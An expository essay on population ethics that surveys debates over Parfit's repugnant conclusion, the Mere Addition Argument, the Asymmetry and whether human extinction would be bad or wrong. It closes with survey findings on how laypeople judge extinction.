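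To find out how good a life barely worth living is, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the philosopher Clark Wolf propose asking how well off a child would have to be for it to be all right to create them, considering only the child's welfare. They expect the answer to be fairly high, which would make life in Z fairly good. Cowie (2016), in *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, objects that a reasonable person could also approve of creating someone who will live on less than three dollars a day, because billions of people have had lives like that. Cowie concludes that we don't know what a life barely worth living is like, and so can't tell whether Z is worse than A.

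This is more cautious than Sikora's claim, but it also faces McMahan's objection, since the comparison might be repugnant whatever life in Z is like. Cowie replies by imagining a world with far fewer people than A and far better lives, so that it compares to A as A compares to Z. The total view ranks A above this world, and Cowie doesn't find that repugnant, although A gives up as much quality of life for numbers as Z does relative to A. But this test requires us to imagine lives that are better than excellent human lives by as much as those are better than lives of muzak and potatoes. Parfit's complaint about Nozick's monster seems to apply here.

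### Whether the total view would ever demand it

Sikora's third defence was that the total view would never in practice require us to add vast numbers of people and so lower the quality of existing lives. Parfit agrees that we could not in fact face a choice between A and Z, because many resources go into bringing each life up to the level where it starts to be worth living, and these produce no surplus of happiness. If there are 100 units of resources and each person uses 10 to reach that level, nine people have only 10 units left between them for making life good. Five people have 50.

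McMahan points out that a utilitarian should find this disappointing. If a greater total is what matters, our inability to raise it by adding people is as regrettable as our inability to make each life better. Parfit makes the same point about the view that only the prevention of suffering matters. On that view, it would be best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed. Someone who holds the view but thinks this would be terrible can't defend it by saying that we are unable to do it.

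Less extreme trade-offs are possible in any case. Parfit thinks a country might have to choose between two rates of population growth, one of which would eventually lead to twice as many people with lives more than half as good. The total view favours the larger population, but Parfit believes most people would think it worse.

Sikora answered McMahan in the same volume of *Ethics* with a six-page note, *Classical utilitarianism and Parfit's repugnant conclusion* (1981). Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) lists both this note and the 1978 essay among the works that defend the conclusion.

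### Glover's suggestion

McMahan found none of these defences convincing, but he shared Sikora's belief that it would not be wrong to add a large, mostly happy group. He therefore had to explain how happy lives could count without leading to Z. The most promising idea he found was Glover's, that we might value certain qualities in people's lives so highly that no number of extra worthwhile lives without them could make up for their loss. Glover compared this with choices within a single life, where there are things we would not give up for any amount of something less valuable.

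A defender of the total view might adopt Glover's suggestion by claiming that what a person most prefers gives that person the most well-being. If you would rather have one great thing than any number of small ones, the small ones could then never add up to as much well-being. McMahan doubts this claim, because you may prefer a course of events for its beauty, say, even though it satisfies fewer of your desires. And when the lives belong to different people, nobody has a preference that ranks them all. He therefore treats Glover's suggestion as an alternative to the total view. It blocks the direct argument for Z, but Parfit had found another argument that does not rely on totals.

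### The Mere Addition Argument

Parfit's argument compares A with two other worlds, A+ and B. The figures here are illustrative.

| World | People and levels | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 100, 10 billion at 60 | 1,600 billion | 80 |
| B | 20 billion at 85 | 1,700 billion | 85 |

A+ differs from A only by the addition of people whose lives are well worth living and whose existence harms nobody. Parfit imagines that the two groups live on either side of the Atlantic before anyone has crossed it, so that no injustice explains the inequality. It is hard to believe that the world would have been better if the second group had never existed. Average well-being is lower in A+, but nobody has lost anything. The inequality in A+ could be avoided only if the worse-off people did not exist, which would do them no good. So A+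 is not worse than A.

B has the same number of people as A+. In the move from A+ to B, the better-off each lose 15 and the worse-off each gain 25. B has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality, and its worst-off people are better off than the worst-off in A+. So B is better than A+.

If B is better than something that is not worse than A, then B can't be worse than A. Yet most people believe that B is worse, because everyone in it has a lower quality of life. McMahan extends the argument by adding another group to B, levelling the result to reach C, and repeating these steps until he reaches Z.

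He also reports a weakness that Ronald Dworkin had noticed in the argument. Imagine a world just like A+ except that the extra group is slightly better off. This world is clearly better than A+, but we may be unable to rank either of them above or below A. If so, "not worse than A" does not mean "at least as good as A", and the argument shows only that B is not worse than A. McMahan thought the argument would still lead to the claim that Z is not worse than A, which he considered bad enough. A series of small steps won't establish this claim, because C could be worse than A even if B is not worse than A and C is not worse than B. But one large step will, if the extra people in A+ are numerous enough and have lives barely worth living from the start.

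Huemer takes a large step of this kind and also removes Dworkin's difficulty. In his example, A contains a million people at level 100. In A+, the same million people live at level 101 and another 99 million live at level 1. In Z, all 100 million live at level 3. A+ is better than A, not merely "not worse", because everyone in A gains and the additional people are glad to be alive. Z is better than A+ because it has a higher total, a higher average and complete equality. So Z is better than A.

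Someone who ignores the welfare of people who exist in only one of two worlds can accept both steps and still reject the result. When A is compared directly with Z, only the original million count, and their welfare falls from 100 to 3, so A is better. On this view, then, A+ is better than A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. Huemer argues that anyone with circular preferences like these would pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with.

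### Where to stop on the way to Z

Glover's suggestion would have to block the step from A+ to B at the point where the valued qualities disappear. McMahan doubts that it can, because A+ and B have the same number of people, so the step doesn't sacrifice quality of life for a larger population. To reject the step, Glover must protect a certain quality of life for some people, even though moving to B would raise the total and the average, increase equality and benefit the worst-off. This seems unreasonable if the protected level is high. If it is low, we still have to accept that a vast population at that level is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which is a milder version of the repugnant conclusion.

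Parfit tried a version of the idea anyway. He suggested that a change may be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even if it brings people a large net benefit. In his example, Mozart's music is lost in the first step down, Haydn's in the next, and then Venice. He admitted that this view sometimes seemed to him "crazy", partly because there is a fairly smooth range of music between Mozart and muzak. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a proof by Arrhenius that makes the difficulty precise. If some number of excellent days is better than any number of drab ones, and small differences in quality connect the two, then somewhere along the range there are two kinds of day that differ by perhaps a pinprick, yet some number of the better kind outweighs any number of the worse. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Parfit, 2016), Parfit was still trying to defend a strong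 form of the view that some goods outrank any quantity of others.

Another way to value happy lives without preferring Z is to subtract a critical level from each life's well-being. If that level is 10, a life at 100 adds 90 and a life at 1 subtracts 9, so Z is a very bad world. But three lives at 5 subtract 15, while one wretched life at −2 subtracts only 12. Adding the wretched life would be better, so this view also implies the Sadistic Conclusion.

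### How philosophers regard the conclusion now

According to Huemer, most philosophers still rejected the repugnant conclusion in 2008. But after decades of searching for a way to avoid it, they know much more about what they must give up to do so. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, note that formal arguments have proved that nobody can avoid it without rejecting some other principle. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that it is a problem not only for utilitarians but for any moral theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal. This gives Sikora a better defence than the three McMahan examined, namely that the total view has a repugnant implication but its rivals may have worse ones.

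Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and demographers published a joint statement in the journal *Utilitas*, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They hold that a theory of population ethics can be minimally adequate without avoiding the conclusion. Spears (2021), one of the 29, explains that they agreed for different reasons: some think the conclusion is true, some are unsure but wouldn't be troubled if it were, and others think it makes no sense. Critics complained that the statement contained little argument and relied on its signatories' reputations. Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position, and that joint papers are normal in a field that economists and philosophers share.

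Tännsjö, who also signed, tries to show that the intuition against Z is unreliable. He warns against asking which world we would prefer to live in, because we would very probably not exist if A came about. He also imagines A as ten billion contented blue whales, and Z as many billions of people whose anxieties and griefs leave their lives barely worth living. He doubts that anyone would find the whales' world obviously better.

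In another of Tännsjö's examples, ten billion people in A use up all the resources, and sentient life on Earth comes to a happy end. In Z, people conserve the resources, and life continues for millions of years with lives that are poor but worthwhile. Tännsjö expects the preference for A to fade, and for many people it probably will. But humanity comes to an end in one of the two worlds, which is the feature McMahan wanted to remove from the case of the nuclear survivors.

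## Whether ending the human race would be wrong

The most likely causes of human extinction, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague, would be terrible even if later generations did not matter. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) describes a case without killing or early deaths. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Would that be bad, and would they have acted wrongly?

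Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes Going Extinct, a process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. The difference is roughly that between dying and being dead. On "equivalence views", extinction is bad only to the extent that Going Extinct involves suffering or early death. On "further-loss views", Being Extinct is bad too, and on "pro-extinctionist views", it is better than carrying on. In Parfit's case nobody suffers or dies early, so an equivalence theorist would have no objection. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held a further-loss view. He called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy.

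Parfit described two groups who would see nothing bad in his case. Some pessimists think it is wrong to inflict on children the suffering that most lives contain. Parfit found this view fairly plausible for earlier centuries, but he thought our successors would be able to prevent most suffering. Some optimists think most lives are worth living, but also hold that an outcome can't be worse, or an act wrong, if it is worse for no one. Parfit rejected both principles because of the identity problem. He thought it would probably be "very much worse" if there were no future people, given what people could achieve over the next million or billion years. He admitted that whether adding happy people is good in itself is a harder question, and that some people have no view about it.

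One can also agree that extinction would be much worse but deny that choosing it is wrong. David Boonin takes this position on the identity problem, arguing that a policy that makes things go far worse isn't wrong if it is worse for no one. Parfit replied that it is wrong to make things go much worse if some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. This principle doesn't imply that the people in Parfit's own case act wrongly, since each of them would lose centuries of life by having children. In Sikora's version, the living lose nothing by having descendants, but some of those descendants will have wretched lives, which looks like a moral flaw in having them.

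### Counting the lives

Suppose that 8 billion people are alive and that each would gain 1 unit of well-being by remaining childless. If they have children instead, 800 billion more people will live, 99 per cent of them with a well-being of +50 and 1 per cent with −50. The happy lives total +39,600 billion units and the miserable ones −400 billion, while the people now alive forgo 8 billion. Continuing the human race is therefore better by about 39 trillion units if all the future lives count, but worse by about 0.4 trillion if only the miserable ones do.

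People usually take the Asymmetry to mean that we are free to have children or not. But if it is read as a rule that counts only misery, it implies that we should stop having children. This conclusion depends little on the gain to the living, because continuing would be 400 billion worse even without that gain. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen writes that Sikora, Stuart Rachels and Nils Holtug have claimed that the Asymmetry favours extinction. Holtug applies Sikora's argument to the last few inhabitants of Earth, who must decide whether to carry on the human race.

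Mogensen thinks the argument fails because it assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to something bad. Defenders of the Asymmetry have a separate reason to deny this. They hold that adding a happy person is neutral, but "neutral" can't mean that the larger population is exactly as good as the smaller one. If it did, adding someone at level 5 and adding the same person at level 6 would both be exactly as good as adding nobody, and so exactly as good as each other. Neutrality has to mean that the larger population is neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. Mogensen then compares three outcomes, to which the labels here are an addition:

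| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists | never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Modest adds two people whose lives are worth living, so by neutrality it is not worse than Alone. Mixed has the same people as Modest, and since Csaba gains 4 while Beom-seok loses only 2, it is plausibly better than Modest. Mixed therefore can't be worse than Alone, even though it adds only one wretched life and one happy one. The philosopher John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because neutral additions cancel out bad things. He thinks this is a reason to give up neutrality, but many of his critics have kept it and accepted that it is greedy.

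Greedy neutrality can also prevent good things from making an outcome better. Suppose that Afryea could live alone at a welfare level of 5, or at 6 with Beom-seok at 1, or that both could live at 5. By neutrality, the world with both at 5 is not better than the one with Afryea alone. But the world with both at 5 is better than the unequal world, which has a lower total. The unequal world therefore can't be better than Afryea living alone, even though she gains from it and Beom-seok's life is worth living. Mogensen's reply thus stops the Asymmetry from supporting extinction, but it makes it hard for anyone who accepts the Asymmetry to say that extinction would be worse than survival, whatever other value they find in survival.

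### The happy lives that would be lost

If the happiness of a future life is a reason to create it, as Sikora held, the case against extinction is simple, and it gets stronger the more happy lives there could be. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second would prevent all future lives. Torres reports estimates that there could be 10^45 people per century in our galaxy, if we count digital people living in computer simulations. Almost any sacrifice by the living would be small compared with the loss of that many lives.

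In a Queen's University abstract, Owen Clifton objects that adding up happiness doesn't explain why losing a utopia would be terrible while losing a dystopia would not. A dystopia with enough people may contain more happiness than a utopia. This is the repugnant conclusion again, and it suggests that most people who dread extinction are not thinking of total happiness.

McMahan appeals to more than totals. Roberts examines his explanation in a 2024 paper on extinction and procreation, which calls extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes. McMahan starts from Glover's infertility pill, which benefits every living person. If the outcome would still be worse if everyone took it, the reason must lie with the people who could have had good lives and now never will. McMahan infers that these people matter for their own sakes, even though they never exist, and that a happy life would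 have benefited them.

Roberts accepts all of this but argues that McMahan's conclusion doesn't follow from it. McMahan also needs the claim that a loss counts against an outcome even when the person who bears it never exists in that outcome. Her loss distinction thesis denies this, so McMahan can't just assume it.

He does argue for it, using Sikora's argument in a new setting. Suppose we could populate a distant planet with a vast number of people, most of them happy but some, with statistical certainty, wretched. McMahan thinks we are required to do so. Roberts agrees only that it is permissible, and she explains why without letting one person's happiness make up for another's misery. Each possible settler has a very good chance of a good life and a small chance of a bad one. We may take that gamble for a child who already exists, so she thinks we may take it for each settler too.

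Roberts has therefore found a real gap in McMahan's explanation, but her own position is unlikely to satisfy someone who finds extinction terrible. She holds that although we may populate the planet, the resulting world, with its miserable minority, is worse than the world in which nobody lives there. If we rank extinction in the same way, and existing people are unaffected, humanity may continue but things would go better if it did not.

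McMahan ends his paper with a dilemma, which Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many of us believe. If the first reason is strong, we will have a duty to have children far more often than most of us will accept. Large numbers make the dilemma less severe. Suppose the happiness of people we create counts for only a tenth of its value. A child at +50 then gives its parents a reason worth 5, which a moderate burden could outweigh, but the 792 billion happy lives in the calculation still count for 3,960 billion, against 408 billion on the other side. A weak reason to have one child can therefore be part of a very strong reason not to end the human race. But this requires small reasons to add up across people without limit, and the same assumption makes the crowded world Z better than A.

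### Who could object

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies T. M. Scanlon's contractualism to extinction. On that theory, an act is wrong if it violates a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. According to Torres, she argues that no one could reasonably reject a principle permitting extinction if the principle had no involuntary bad effects on the interests of current people, so the extinction would not be wrong. On this view, a plague or forced sterilization would be wrong because of what it did to its victims, but it would not be wrong for people to freely choose extinction if that left the living better off, as in the calculation above.

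Contractualism is a theory about wrongness, so a contractualist can still think it would be a pity if humanity ended. But it isn't obvious that only existing people may object. If we let merely possible people claim a happy existence, they too would have grounds for rejecting a principle that permits extinction. If we instead confine objections to people who will exist, contractualists have to explain why the 8 billion wretched people in the calculation, who will exist if humanity continues, could not reject a principle that allows their creation. Sikora's argument from the unhappy minority is therefore as much a problem for contractualists as for the utilitarians he was addressing.

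Pummer can answer that problem because, on his view, the happy lives give us a permitting reason to continue. He also finds it absurd that a duty to maximize well-being could require everyone alive to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future contains 10^40 happy people rather than 10^20. He doesn't deny that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction, only that it comes from the happiness of possible people, who will have no complaint if they never exist.

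### The value of humanity and its projects

Ending the human race might be wrong because of the value of humanity itself. Frick, who defends the Asymmetry, takes this view in *On the survival of humanity* (2017). He contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximize the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is worth valuing for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. On this second account, a person can regret the end of the human race without believing that each happy child who is never conceived is a loss.

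Bennett's 1978 rule gave no weight to the happiness of people we don't create, but he still thought it would be unfortunate if humanity died out soon, because humanity would leave important business unfinished. *Unfinished Business* develops his suggestion and distinguishes it from the idea that extinction would mean a great loss of welfare. Torres gives completing science as an example. Bennett's idea explains why an early end would be worse than a late one, but it gives no reason to continue once the business is done.

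Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, objects that any view of this kind will face conflicts between the additional value and the welfare of future people. Suppose that humanity could survive only if nearly everyone led a wretched life. Humanity's final value would count in favour of survival and the misery would count against it. Fanciullo argues that these views can't plausibly settle such conflicts, whereas a view based on welfare alone avoids them. This doesn't refute the views, since values often conflict in ethics, but it does show that humanity's value can't settle the question by itself. Frick faces a further problem if he accepts greedy neutrality, because adding billions of neutral lives might cancel out the good of humanity's survival.

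Other philosophers consider what the living would lose. According to Handfield's *A good exit*, James Lenman compares our dismay at the prospect of extinction to that of people who had planned to have children and learn that they can't. Many of our activities will end prematurely if there are no later generations to carry them on. Samuel Scheffler goes further, arguing in a passage in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* that in one specific sense humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. If we knew that the human race was about to disappear, we would find it much harder to treat anything else as mattering.

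These are reasons for existing people to avoid extinction, so Sikora's condition that other things be equal excludes them. But they also cast doubt on whether that condition could hold. If Scheffler is right, a generation that knew it was the last would lose much of what makes life worthwhile, and the gain of 1 unit each in the calculation would not occur. Roberts makes a similar point about Glover's pill, that it is hard to imagine people being better off when nobody can have a baby or enjoy anyone else's.

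Lenman also noticed a limit to this kind of reason. Humanity will die out eventually, so some generation will have its projects cut short, and from an impersonal standpoint it is not very obvious that it matters which one. Handfield replies that postponement still benefits the people who would otherwise have come last. It isn't worse for those who come last instead, because without the postponement they would not have existed. Reasons based on effects on particular people therefore always favour going on. This argument relies on the identity problem, and it is uncomfortable because each generation escapes the misfortune by creating the people who will suffer it.

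### If there is more suffering, or suffering counts for more

In the calculation, continuing is better by a wide margin because only one life in a hundred is wretched. If happiness and misery counted equally, nearly half of future lives would have to be wretched for extinction to be better. If each unit of misery counted ten times as much as a unit of happiness, one wretched life in eleven would be enough. With one wretched life in a hundred, misery would have to count about 99 times as much as happiness for extinction to be better.

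Negative utilitarians give happiness no weight against suffering. R. N. Smart objected in 1958 that they should welcome a weapon that instantly and painlessly killed every human being. Mogensen notes that the objection overlooks other animals. If only human beings died out, total suffering might not fall, so the view favours the extinction of every creature that can suffer. He adds that few philosophers now take the view seriously, though many accept some version of the idea behind it, that we must respond to suffering in a way we need not respond to the mere absence of pleasure.

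A more moderate view holds that some suffering is so terrible that no amount of happiness can outweigh it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* defends this view against Mogensen's objection that it makes extinction desirable. It argues that one can combine the view with other principles that count against extinction, and also that one can reasonably doubt that extinction would be bad if it resulted from voluntary childlessness. In a December 2025 interview with Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen took the arguments for extinction seriously but concluded that we should remain committed to humanity's survival.

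Häyry (2024), in *The Unthinkable Conclusion*, presents an argument for extinction that gives suffering no special weight. He thinks that every family line, given enough time, will produce someone whose life is not worth living, however careful the first parents are. If we also hold that we should not routinely sacrifice a few people for the benefit of many, it is always wrong to have children. Häyry doesn't endorse this conclusion, but he argues that adding these two premises to Parfit's views would lead to it. The claim about family lines applies Sikora's starting point to descendants, and it is hard to dispute over a long enough period. The premise about sacrifice is more doubtful, because people who have a child are not using that child's distant descendants as a means to make others happy.

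Handfield argues that the longer the species lasts, the more likely it is that extinction would be better. Even on theories that treat good lives as valuable, it is better that a population not exist if everyone in it falls below some low level of well-being. Some later generation may then face a tragic conflict between its own strong reasons to go on and an impartial duty to be the last.

### What people think about extinction

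Psychologists have tested Parfit's comparison of the two wars on laypeople. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 1,251 British and 855 American participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the latter as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other groups considered altered versions of the catastrophes.

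| Version | British participants who found extinction uniquely bad | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but survivors' descendants would have a long, utopian future | 77% | 67% |

The version with sterility is the closest to Parfit's thousand-year case, since nobody dies in the catastrophe. It roughly doubled the British figure, but the American increase was not statistically significant. The utopian version had the largest effect. It described a future without war, crime or sadness, which removes most of Sikora's unhappy minority, but it also included the statement that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. We therefore can't tell whether participants minded the loss of happy people or the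 loss of that knowledge and culture. Among people who regarded reducing existential risk as the most important cause, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad even without the description of utopia.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and his co-authors asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, a question close to the one Sikora and Narveson disagreed about. The average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, barely above the midpoint, yet 78 per cent of the sample considered extinction bad. Those who thought an additional happy person makes the world better were somewhat more likely to find extinction bad, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

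Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found slightly lower figures. In two American samples and one Chinese sample, 66 to 70 per cent of participants said that extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, 7 to 9 per cent said it would be good, and the rest said neither. On average, participants considered it bad even if it involved no suffering, so most don't seem to hold what Torres calls an equivalence view. The reasons they endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. The loss of progress is closer to Bennett's argument about unfinished business than to Sikora's argument about happy lives. A duty to protect future generations could mean a duty to bring them about or only a duty to treat them well if they come.
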